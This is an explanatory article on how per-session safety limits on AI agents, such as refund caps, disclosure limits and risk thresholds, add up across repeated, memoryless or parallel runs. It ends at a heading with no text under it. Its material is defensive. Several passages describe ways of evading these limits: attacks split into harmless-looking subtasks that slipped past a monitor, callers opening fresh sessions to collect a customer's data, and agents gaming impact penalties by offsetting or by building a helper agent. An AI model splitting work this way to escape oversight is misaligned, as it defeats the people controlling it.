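# Safety limits on AI agents across repeated, memoryless and parallel runs

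## How a limit kept in every run can be broken overall

A safety limit on an AI agent is a rule that restricts how much harm the agent may cause or risk causing. It may cap the money the agent can pay out, the personal data it can disclose, or the chance that it does something irreversible without permission. Developers mostly write such rules for a single run and check them inside that run. But a company may start the same agent thousands of times a day, and its owners and customers bear the total harm. Every run can stay within its limit while the runs together cause or risk far more harm than the company would have agreed to.

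Versions of this problem existed before AI agents. Differential privacy gives statisticians a way to calculate how much a long series of individually harmless answers can reveal about confidential records. Engineers who train machines by trial and error can use constrained reinforcement learning to keep the total of an unwanted quantity below a bound. Philosophers have asked whether a risk that is acceptable once is still acceptable when someone takes it a million times. Most of the work on AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

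### Agents, episodes and memory

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. In the agents discussed here, a large language model makes the decisions. It reads its instructions and the situation, calls a tool (to look up an order or issue a payment, for example), reads the result, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. This whole process, from a fresh start to its end, is called an *episode*, or equivalently a "run" or "session".

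A *stateless invocation* is a call to a model or agent that carries over nothing from earlier calls unless someone supplies it. Anthropic offers an interface of this kind for its Claude models. According to the company's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who wants to continue a conversation resends all of it with every request, although a beta feature can hold it on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes between requests. The earlier turns need not be ones that Claude produced, so a running total written into the conversation is only as trustworthy as whoever sends it.

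OpenAI's *Running agents* lists four ways for developers to carry a conversation from one turn to the next: in their own application, in their own storage, or in either of two kinds of record on OpenAI's servers. But a customer who opens a new conversation may well get an agent that has no record of the earlier one.

### Why most limits end with the run

Anthropic also runs agents for its customers, and its *Session budgets* explains how a customer can cap a session's spending on computing. The customer can set the same cap on a deployment, the standing configuration that starts sessions, and Anthropic then copies it onto each session. According to the documentation, a $20 cap on a deployment that starts 500 sessions therefore permits about $10,000 of spending in total. This cap covers only the cost of running the agent, but a per-session limit on refunds would add up in the same way.

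Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has caps on the number of model calls and the amount of text processed. Each cap applies to one invocation. When a developer reuses the same agent, it keeps its conversation history but the counters restart, so they don't track its total use across invocations.

Safeguards against attack also work one run at a time. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that every such defence they knew of, including input filters, classifiers that check each tool call and ceilings on privileges, clears its record of risk when a run ends. They do not blame sloppy engineering, because a defence that starts from the same point each time is easier to analyse, and the benchmarks for such defences also set one task per run.

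### A customer-service agent with three limits

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 10,000 customer-service sessions a day and starts each one without memory. In each session, it may refund up to $50 and disclose one field of a customer's ten-field record. Its chance of taking an unauthorised irreversible action, such as deleting an account without being asked, is at most 1 in 100,000 per session.

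That is a busy agent, but a realistic one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, processes more than 2 million resolutions a week by the company's own count, or about 285,000 a day. Fin serves more than 8,000 businesses, which average about 36 resolutions a day each, so the imagined retailer would be one of its larger clients.

Assume that the agent keeps all three limits in every session.

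### Sums

Ten thousand refunds of $50 come to $500,000 a day. On most days the agent would pay out far less, because most customers do not want a refund. But the limit still allows the full $500,000, and a single cause, such as a failed delivery service or a trick that spreads on a forum, could lead thousands of customers to ask for refunds on the same afternoon.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a case of this sort. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company that owned them tolerated $250,000 of exposure in a day, where exposure means the loss that would remain after cancellations and recoveries. On an ordinary day the agents bought at different times and stayed well within the $250,000. Then a supplier's price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every purchase passed its own check, but the fleet overran the company's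 tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Ten agents were safe under the same rules. Two hundred overran the tolerance by a factor of 9.7 and a thousand by a factor of 48, again with no agent breaking a rule. Mohammadi chose the model's parameters, so the multiples would differ elsewhere, but the overrun would have the same cause, which is that a check on one purchase has no access to the running total.

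### Combinations

A caller who contacts the retailer ten times and asks about a different field each time ends up with the whole record. Unlike the harm from a running total of dollars, the harm here does not grow evenly with the number of fields. A date of birth, an address or the last digits of a card may each be of little use alone, but together they may be enough to impersonate the customer at a bank.

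KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, distinguish cumulative from compositional harms by what a reviewer could notice. In a cumulative harm, each step adds some visible risk, and someone who inspects that step alone might object to it. In a compositional harm, each step is lawful in itself, the harm requires every step, and only the whole chain carries the information out of the setting in which the person shared it. (Elsewhere, "composition" is used more broadly for anything that several episodes do together, including sums.) Their imagined case is a cancer survivor whom the law allows to withhold an old diagnosis from an insurer. The survivor has told a chatbot about a fear of relapse. Later, the chatbot helps fill in the insurance form and mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons, but not cancer. The insurer's software rates the applicant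 as a higher risk.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) also provides experimental evidence. Several agents each held a table that was not sensitive on its own. For example, one table linked customer numbers to names, another linked them to purchases, and a third held insurance claims. An attacking agent questioned the agents in turn and could infer from individually harmless answers that a customer named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one. When the defending agents' only safeguard was to reason step by step before answering, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. The experimenters had given the attacker a correct plan of questions, so an attacker that had to devise its own would probably succeed less often.

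People have already exploited this gap on purpose. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recounts how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other instances of Claude carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed against this tactic.

Even a better monitor on each run may not catch an attack split across several runs. Wu and colleagues prove that if such an attack and a matching innocent series are statistically identical in everything the monitor receives over the whole series, the monitor will raise an alarm equally often on both, however capable it is. To catch nine attacks in ten, it must also flag nine innocent series in ten. This is a strong assumption, and clearing the monitor's memory does not by itself make it true. Where it does hold, only evidence from outside the runs can help distinguish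 the two.

Within a single session, keeping a record of earlier steps makes limits much easier to enforce. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a safety monitor for agents that use tools and tests it on 95 unsafe sequences written for the purpose. The monitor caught none when it judged each turn alone. With a record of the session so far, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on 25 legitimate sequences. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly proposes bans on combinations of action types, which a component outside the model enforces by consulting the session's history. The agent cannot forge or reset that history, but the caller can get around the bans by ending the session and starting another. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, judges disclosure by combination to be the outcome that step-by-step controls address least.

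### Accumulated probability

The limit on unauthorised actions fails in a different manner, since on most days nothing happens at all. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one session and *N* the number of sessions. One session passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the sessions are independent, which means that a failure in one tells nothing about the others, all *N* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one failure is

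1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at its permitted maximum of 1 in 100,000 and *N* = 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in a day, just over 50% in a week and 95% in thirty days. The expected number of failures per day is *N* times *p*, which works out to one every ten days, or about 36 a year.

Larger values of *p* get there much sooner. Wu and colleagues point out that a defence which works 95% of the time on one task is more likely than not to have failed at least once after fourteen tasks. When the chance of failure differs from session to session, the chance of at least one failure in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this formula for what they call aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and they stress that a few unusual queries often account for much of that risk. They also note that developers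 evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. If the retailer tested its agent on 1,000 sessions before launch, it would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

The expected number of failures is the same whether or not sessions fail independently, because averages add up either way, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes independence. If all failures came from a faulty software update that made every session fail on one day in 100,000, each session would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and the yearly average would still be 36. But the chance of any failure on a given day would drop from 9.5% to 1 in 100,000, and when failures did happen, all 10,000 sessions that day would fail. Anderson thinks linked failures among instances of one model are likely.

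The formula does not need full independence, however. Wu and colleagues show that if each run fails with probability at least *p*, whatever happened in the runs before it, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is a lower bound. By the same reasoning, it is an upper bound if that probability is never more than *p*, whatever happened before. Their own experiment gives reason not to assume either condition. With only a per-run defence in place, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of series of five runs and 6.2% of series of ten. If the chance per run had been constant, the figure would have reached about 11% at twenty runs, but it stayed at 6.2%, perhaps because some of the attacks that had failed ten times do not work at all.

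### Repeated, memoryless and parallel runs

How hard it is to control a total depends on how the runs relate to one another. When runs happen one after another, someone could check the total between runs and decide whether the next may start. If the runs are also memoryless, the agent cannot do this itself, because the tenth call about a record looks to it like the first. Unless something outside the session supplies the count, the agent cannot follow an instruction never to reveal more than three fields to the same caller.

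Parallel runs also remove the pause between runs. If the retailer's sessions last ten minutes on average, about 70 are in progress at any moment. All 70 could check a central total, find $50 left, and each refund $50. Similarly, the caller who wanted ten fields can open ten chat windows and get all ten in the time it takes to get one.

Making the per-run check stricter is not a practical solution. If the retailer can bear $20,000 of refunds a day, dividing that among its 10,000 daily sessions allows only $2 each, which wouldn't cover a refund for a broken $40 kettle. A limit of one disclosed field per session can't be lowered without banning disclosure altogether. The agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 365 million sessions to reduce the chance of any unauthorised action in a year to 1%, and no trial of realistic size could confirm that rate.

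### What has to be added up

The alternative is to keep a running total across runs. Somebody then has to decide what to count, which runs the total covers, who keeps it, and when the agent must stop.

A *unit of aggregation* is the scope within which costs are added up and compared with the limit, such as a session, a customer account, an affected person or a whole deployment. A *budget* is the total cost allowed within one such unit. A *charge* is the cost recorded for one action, fixed before the agent takes it. A *ledger* is the record of charges already made against a budget. Mohammadi's proposal for fleets of agents has the same parts. It keeps the ledger and sets the charges outside the agent, so that a compromised agent cannot understate the charge for its next action.

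For refunds, the retailer might choose the whole deployment over one day as the unit and $20,000 as the budget. With $19,970 in the ledger, a $50 refund has to wait or go to a human. For disclosures, the natural unit is the person whom the record describes, and that person's total cannot reset at midnight, because a stranger who learned their address yesterday still has it today. Unauthorised actions are harder to handle, because by the time the ledger records one, the customer's account is already deleted. The retailer therefore has to count the chance of such an action against the budget, and someone has to estimate that chance before the session begins.

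## Stating the limit so that it survives repetition

Some limits need no running total, because an agent that keeps them in every episode also keeps them overall. We can write an episode as the list of steps the agent takes, and *e*₁*e*₂…*e*ₙ for the list formed by putting *n* episodes end to end. A limit *survives repetition* if *e*₁*e*₂…*e*ₙ satisfies it whenever *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ each do. A proof of this must cover every possible choice of episodes, but one counterexample is enough to refute it, and two short episodes usually provide one. For parallel runs the test is the same, except that steps from different episodes may be interleaved in the combined list.

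### Bans on a single step

A rule such as "never reveal a password" still holds across repeated episodes. Every step in the long list comes from one of the episodes, so if no episode contains a banned step, neither does the long list. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so it also covers parallel runs.

"No single refund above $50" also bans a single step, so it survives repetition too. But it doesn't protect much, since an agent can pay a $200 refund in four parts.

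The proof assumes that the ban holds in every episode, but an instruction in the prompt may not ensure that. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents obey prohibitions in a prompt less as a conversation grows longer, but keep following instructions to do something. An operator who checks only that the agent still writes its log entries would therefore miss the problem. Repeating the prohibition every few turns restores compliance. Resetting the conversation after a certain amount of text is another remedy, but it would make most of the other limits below harder to keep if the conversation holds the only record of earlier steps.

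Withholding a tool is safer than asking the model not to use it because, as *Concordat* (2026) puts it, the rule becomes a property of the interface instead of a request. In the paper's experiments, the restriction itself did little harm. The problems came from what the model did when it found that it could not act, which better instructions can address.

### Bans on a combination or an order of steps

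*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each agent does its ordinary job, but together they send private payroll information outside the company.

Suppose the rule is that no episode may contain a step of type A (reading payroll data) followed by a step of type B (sending something outside). An episode with only A and an episode with only B each satisfy the rule, but running the first and then the second breaks it. In general, the number of A-then-B pairs in *e*₁*e*₂ (*e*₁ followed by *e*₂) is the number in *e*₁, plus the number in *e*₂, plus the number of As in *e*₁ times the number of Bs in *e*₂. Checking each episode separately can keep the first two terms at zero and still miss the pairs counted by the third.

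Rules that *require* an order, by contrast, survive repetition. If every refund must follow an identity check in the same episode, then every refund in the long list also follows an identity check.

*OpenAgentFlow* deals with the payroll case by checking each agent's actions at a shared checkpoint just before they take effect. When a tool returns a sensitive value, the checkpoint records the value and its source, then compares later messages and files with that record. It can therefore detect a phone number from the company's contacts in an outgoing email without relying on the emailing agent to report where the number came from. In a test of 300 cases, it blocked 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocked about 8% of the harmless actions. It can miss disguised or partly rewritten values, so a salary that the finance agent has added into a department total would probably be harder to catch than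 one it has copied. The record also covers only one session, which here means a shared task that may include runs by several agents.

*Bounded Agents* tracks types of action instead of values. Before each new action, the component that keeps the session's history checks whether it would complete a forbidden pair. The component can also check for longer forbidden sequences in which no pair of steps is forbidden by itself, such as reading a document, writing a copy and sending the copy to a colleague.

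The paper proves a soundness theorem for the forbidden pairs. Suppose that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires both action types in at least one forbidden pair. Then no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. To produce one, the agent would have to take both actions in a forbidden pair, but when it requested the second, the first would already be in the history and the component would refuse.

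The proof relies on three assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** When the experimenters removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data-stealing attacks on a standard benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.
- **The component admits actions one at a time.** Otherwise one sub-agent could ask to read a file while another asks to send an email, and both requests would pass against an empty history.
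- **The list does not change during a session.** The declared task may waive some pairs, but only before the session starts.

Even when all three hold, an attacker can still read in one session and send in the next. This was the only one to succeed of 24 attack variants that the author designed to reach a forbidden outcome. Another weakness is that the history records the type of each action but not its content. In 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded in a separate test, the malicious step was the same type of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar entry.

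The theorem would also hold for a history that covered every session. But then the first confidential document any agent read would block all outside email from then on. A longer history is only usable if it covers something narrower than the whole company, such as one document or one customer.

### Caps on a total

Let *C*(*e*) be the total amount that counts against the limit in episode *e*, such as the dollars refunded, and suppose that *C*(*e*) ≤ *b* in every episode. Then the total over *n* episodes is at most *nb*, and exactly *nb* if every episode reaches its cap. For example, two episodes that each refund $50 stay within a $50 cap per episode but refund $100 together, so the cap does not keep the total to $50 when episodes repeat.

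A cap of zero is the exception when costs cannot be negative, because adding zeros gives zero. This also explains why bans on a single step survive, since they cap the number of banned steps at zero. Caps on a maximum survive too, because the largest refund in a sequence of episodes is the largest refund in one of them. Whoever writes a limit should therefore ask whether the harm depends on the largest event or on all of them together.

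### Caps on a probability or an expected cost

An observer can tell from an episode's record whether it broke any of the limits described so far. The record isn't enough to check a limit like "the chance of an unauthorised deletion is at most 1 in 100,000", because an episode without a deletion is compatible with any chance below 100%.

Computer scientists similarly distinguish trace properties from hyperproperties. In *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), a *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it could produce. A cap on probability also requires knowing how likely each run is. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that a monitor that follows one run as it happens generally cannot enforce a policy that requires comparing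 several. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) covers monitors that follow several runs, either one session at a time or in parallel. To enforce a cap on probability, either kind would still need someone to supply the probabilities.

A cap on probability does not survive. If two independent episodes each fail with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 2*p* − *p*², which is greater than *p* whenever *p* is between 0 and 1. What does hold for any number of episodes is Boole's inequality:

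P(at least one failure) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

The right-hand side is the expected number of failing episodes. The number of failing episodes is at least 1 whenever anything fails, so its average cannot be smaller than the chance that something fails. This holds whether or not the episodes are independent. For the retailer's 10,000 daily sessions, the upper bound is 10%, close to the 9.5% chance of failure if the sessions are independent.

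Engineers use the inequality to turn one limit on a whole plan into many smaller ones. If the chance of any failure must stay below *ξ*, they give each part of the plan its own bound and require the bounds to add up to at most *ξ*, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) sets out. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to sharing out a scarce resource. The shares need not be equal, and a planner can give more of the permitted risk to the parts where caution costs most. (Whether the total risk is acceptable in the first place is a moral question.)

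The expected total cost of a sequence of episodes is exactly the sum of their expected costs, whether or not the episodes are independent. If each episode has an expected cost of at most *c*, the expected total over *n* episodes is therefore at most *nc*, not *c*. Constrained reinforcement learning commonly uses limits on expected cost in training.

An expected cost, like the average number of failures, is a poor guide to any particular day. For the retailer, an expected refund of $5 per session may mean about $50,000 every day, or $500,000 on one day in ten and nothing on the others.

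### Caps on change from a baseline

The last kind of limit restricts how much an agent may change its surroundings. Its best-studied form is the *impact penalty*, a deduction from an agent's reward for side effects that its designer did not list in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

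where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the step, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far apart the two are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three choices of *s*′ in small simulated worlds.

When the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent is penalized for every change since it began, including changes that other people make. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three measures of difference, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have left the world different from the starting state.

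The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have fallen off the belt and broken. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which returned the world to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

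The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at just its latest step. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it afterwards. This baseline avoided both failures under every measure tested.

The stepwise baseline, however, has a serious weakness for repeated runs because it moves forward with the agent. Suppose an agent may change a customer's $1,000 credit limit by up to $50 from the baseline. The agent raises the limit by $50 in each of ten sessions, and a manager adds $200 between the second and third.

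| After session | Credit limit | Change from starting state | Change from never having acted | Change from inaction at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,050 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $1,100 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| 3 | $1,350 | $350 | $150 | $50 |
| 10 | $1,700 | $700 | $500 | $50 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent never breaks its $50 cap, even though it adds $500 in total. The other two baselines would have stopped it at the second session. The starting-state baseline also counts the manager's $200 against the agent, which could give the agent a reason to reverse the manager's decision.

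A fixed baseline helps only if it is set at the start of the whole sequence. A memoryless agent that measures from the start of its own session finds a $50 change every time, under any of the three definitions.

The stepwise baseline can still limit the overall change if someone adds up the steps. In the table, ten changes of $50 come to the full $500. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) proposes a penalty that works this way. It measures how much each action alters the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, and adds up these amounts over the agent's plan. Splitting an action into smaller ones cannot reduce the sum, because the smaller changes always add up to at least the overall change. But the agent works in long periods called epochs, and the record of past penalties resets with each one, so a long epoch only delays the problem.

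*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method for language-model agents that also compares each action with a cautious alternative at the same step. Several weaker models or other evaluators score both, and the penalty grows with the difference between their scores. The weight of the penalty rises after each bad outcome and falls after each good one. The method guarantees that the long-run average rate of bad outcomes stays at or below a chosen target. A limit on the average survives repetition, since combining episodes that each average at most 1% gives an overall average of at most 1%. But the number of bad outcomes keeps growing. At a 1% rate, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day may cause 100 bad outcomes a day indefinitely.

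In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains why no baseline is best in every respect. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, but once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Worse, a car that accelerates towards a red light may receive a penalty at that moment for the pedestrian it is predicted to hit. Hitting the pedestrian then becomes the default outcome, so the car receives no further penalty for doing it and may receive one for braking. The stepwise baseline discourages all offsetting, including the kind that people want. Krakovna suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose the reward if it put the vase back. However,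 the agent must then know how much time has passed since the start. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state, which makes it easier to use for an agent with little memory.

The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found that such penalties can also make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later. For example, a robot might earn a reward for reaching a blue button and incur a penalty whenever a step changes how easily it could reach a red one. If it can first disable its own ability to move towards the red button for a long while, it incurs one penalty for doing so and then almost none on its way to the blue button. Pressing the red button was never its goal, but the penalty depends on what the robot could do, and disabling itself changes that.

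Armstrong first made this argument about the stepwise baseline, but *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* concludes that the inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, not because the baseline moves. The inconsistency can affect the other two baselines as well. A limit on a sequence is therefore safer if it penalizes what the agent has done, such as dollars paid, than if it penalizes changes in the agent's abilities.

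The stepwise baseline has another loophole, which Armstrong describes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The agent builds a second agent to do the work and then does nothing itself, so its behaviour matches the baseline and its penalty drops to zero. Krakovna replied that the penalty for building the second agent could include a forecast of that agent's effects. Armstrong doubted this would be enough, because that penalty might still be smaller than the one for doing the work directly. Counting a helper's actions and its creator's toward the same total would avoid the need for a forecast.

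All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that it often isn't. For example, a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash.

### Rewriting a per-episode limit

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who has a limit on one episode and wants a limit on the sequence:

1. Write down what the limit measures and what counts as one step.
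2. Look for two episodes that each keep the limit and together break it. If a proof shows that none exist, leave the limit as it is and enforce it through the tools where possible.
3. Otherwise, choose a limit for the whole sequence, starting from the harm that would be tolerable overall and not from the old per-episode number. This includes deciding what the sequence covers, such as one day or one customer.
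4. Work out what each episode must inherit from the earlier ones, and have something outside the agent keep it.
5. Keep the old limit as well if it still does some good within a single episode.

The inheritance in step 4 depends on the kind of limit:

| Kind of limit | What the next episode must inherit |
|---|---|
| Ban on a single step | Nothing |
| Ban on a combination or order | The relevant earlier steps, and their order if it matters |
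| Cap on a total | The total so far |
| Cap on a probability | The sum of the risk bounds already used |
| Cap on an expected cost | The sum of the expected costs already used |
| Cap on change from a baseline | The original baseline, or the sum of the changes so far |

The new limit on the customer-service agent's refunds is the daily budget of $20,000, and each session must start from the total already refunded that day. The $50 cap is still worth keeping because it limits how much a deceived agent can give away in one session before anyone notices.

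For disclosures, one episode reveals a date of birth and the other reveals an address. A suitable replacement might let unverified callers learn at most three different fields of any one customer's record, ever, and never both the date of birth and the address. Each new session must receive the set of fields already revealed, because a count alone would not show whether either of those two was among them. If the set covers all callers, it also limits what several strangers can learn by pooling their answers. However, a stranger can use up the allowance, and a genuine customer who then calls without identification will have to wait for a human.

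For unauthorised irreversible actions, it is best to start by turning as much of the limit as possible into a ban on a single step. Suppose only 2% of sessions legitimately need to delete an account. If the retailer withholds the deletion tool from the rest, only 73,000 sessions a year can cause this harm, instead of 3.65 million. By Boole's inequality, the yearly risk then stays within 1% if each of those sessions has at most a 1 in 7.3 million chance of causing the harm, compared with 1 in 365 million before.

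That is still far too small to test, so the retailer could also require a human to approve each deletion. *Bounded Agents* describes a suitable mechanism, in which each approval works only once, for one exact action in one session. If the approver lets through at most 1 in 1,000 unauthorised requests, and the agent can make only one request per session, the agent can attempt an unauthorised deletion in up to 1 in 7,300 of these sessions without exceeding the overall limit. About 22,000 independent, representative trials without an attempt would support that rate with 95% confidence.

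## Whether a risk threshold can be applied one act at a time

Many safety limits take the form "do not act if the chance of serious harm is greater than *t*". If an agent acts repeatedly, each act can meet this limit while the chance that at least one causes serious harm rises above *t*. Some moral philosophers go further and argue that the rule contradicts itself, because it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Their examples are about people deciding whether to shoot, punish or go to war, but a developer who sets a threshold for an agent faces the same argument.

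### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006) posed the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a story about a marksman. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The marksman accepts an *absolutist* moral theory, one that forbids certain kinds of act however much good they would do. This theory allows killing someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who endangers them by accident. The marksman cannot tell whether the skiers are acting deliberately or by accident.

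Suppose each of two skiers has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the marksman may shoot when the chance of hitting an innocent person is at most 5%. The rule permits each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both when it is applied to the two shots together.

Why not use a different rule? Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolute prohibition can deal with uncertainty in only three ways, all of them bad:

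- **Forbid any risk.** Almost every act has some chance of being wrong. People who think it always wrong to break a promise can never be sure that they haven't made one and forgotten it, so they could do nothing at all.
- **Forbid only certainty.** Hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.
- **Set a threshold.** This breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both.

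The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one uncut, so the principle does not apply. The skier case is different, because shooting one skier has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

With *t* = 5%, the argument runs as follows:

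1. The agent may do something if its chance of serious harm is at most 5% and the benefit is large enough. Above 5%, no benefit is large enough.
2. Act A has a 4% chance of harm and a large benefit, whether or not the agent also does B. So the agent may do A whether or not it does B.
3. In the same way, the agent may do B whether or not it does A.
4. By the Two Rights principle, the agent may do both.
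5. Doing both is also something the agent does, and it has a 7.84% chance of harm.
6. By the rule in step 1, the agent may not do both. This contradicts step 4.

Anyone who wants to escape the contradiction has to reject one of the first five steps.

### Giving up the threshold

Huemer would reject the rule itself. If certain harm counts against an act with a finite weight *W*, then a chance *p* of that harm can count with weight *pW*. In the example, the agent may do A if its benefit is worth more than 0.04*W*, and likewise for B. Together the benefits are then worth more than 0.08*W*, which outweighs the expected harm of both acts. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the absolute limit, because a large enough benefit can now justify even certain harm.

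A safety limit on an AI that gives way to a large enough estimate of the benefit would fail in the cases where people need it most. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) considers a system that has concluded that killing millions of people would do the most good. The system could in principle be right, but it is far more likely that its goals have gone wrong.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to the multiplication. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to maximise some value, such as an investor comparing expected returns. But a rule against lying may express the respect that one person owes another rather than aim to minimise lying, and it isn't clear what 4% of disrespect would be. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, someone in a boat can reach only one of two groups of three drowning people, with a 98% chance of arriving in time for one group and a 97% chance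 for the other. Tenenbaum thinks it may well be permissible to toss a coin to give each group a fair chance, whereas multiplication always favours the group with the 98% chance.

### Keeping people separate

Three other philosophers, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, keep the threshold but apply it to each person who might suffer the harm. On their view, a constraint against killing protects individuals, and each individual can object only to the risk that he or she bears. Each skier bears a 4% risk of wrongful death and nobody bears the combined risk of 7.84%, so the marksman may shoot both. The view also explains why a country may have criminal courts, although they will almost certainly convict some innocent people over the years.

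Huemer points out that two acts can threaten the same person. If one person bears both 4% risks, that person's total risk is 7.84%, and the contradiction returns. This will often happen with a customer-service agent, since customers come back.

The view also has trouble with harms that fall on people at random. Suppose *t* is 10% and a soldier in a just war has two ways to end it. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer randomly pick one of ten cities, each with a million civilians, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. As Huemer notes, no civilian in those cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the per-person rule forbids shooting the brother and permits destroying the city.

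In Tenenbaum's example, you want to drive to the shops for a pair of running shoes, but your car will release a virus that spreads across the world and almost certainly kills one person within the hour. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, which would be small enough to ignore if you were giving one passenger a lift. The trip is still wrong, because you know beforehand that it will almost certainly kill a particular person, even though you don't know who.

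### Judging each choice alone

Critics of thresholds also object that any value of *t* is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a value from the principle of *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to think of a reason to choose the dominated option.

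Imagine that you have tickets to a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You can't remember, and you can't reach her. For someone who thinks promises absolutely binding, the outcomes from best to worst are:

1. painting, having promised
2. going to the game, having promised nothing
3. painting, having promised nothing
4. going to the game, having promised to paint

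Let *q* be the chance that you promised. Painting gives you a chance *q* of the second-best outcome or better, while going to the game gives you a chance of 1 − *q*. For every other outcome, painting is at least as likely to give you that outcome or better. So painting dominates exactly when *q* is 50% or more. The argument uses only the order of the outcomes, so you don't have to decide how many times worse a broken promise is than a missed game.

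A 50% threshold is much too lax for serious harm, and Tarsney agrees that a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. The 50% figure is a minimum standard of caution in the simplest case. It falls to 40% if your team has a one-in-three chance of losing and you would rather paint than watch it lose. Dominance can therefore give a threshold a principled basis, but a developer who wants a threshold of 5%, or 1 in 100,000, needs a further argument for that number.

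Tarsney then answers the contradiction by denying that the risk threshold applies to a pair of separate choices. The marksman should judge each shot by its own risk, and if both are permissible, so is the pair. This fits duty-based theories, which already do not weigh one choice against another. For example, they forbid telling a lie now to prevent yourself from telling five equally bad lies later.

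But the verdict depends on what counts as one choice. Suppose the marksman can hit both skiers with a single bullet. If separate shots are also possible, Tarsney treats the single shot as carrying out two choices, each with a 4% risk, and permits it. If the single bullet is the only way to stop them, there is one choice, with a 7.84% risk, and the threshold forbids it. So the marksman may fire the single bullet only if separate shots are also possible, which Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive.

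The same question often comes up with software agents. An agent might delete two accounts with one tool call or with two. A safeguard that checks the risk of each call would block the first method and allow the second, even though customers could lose the same thing either way.

### Accepting a forbidden series of permitted acts

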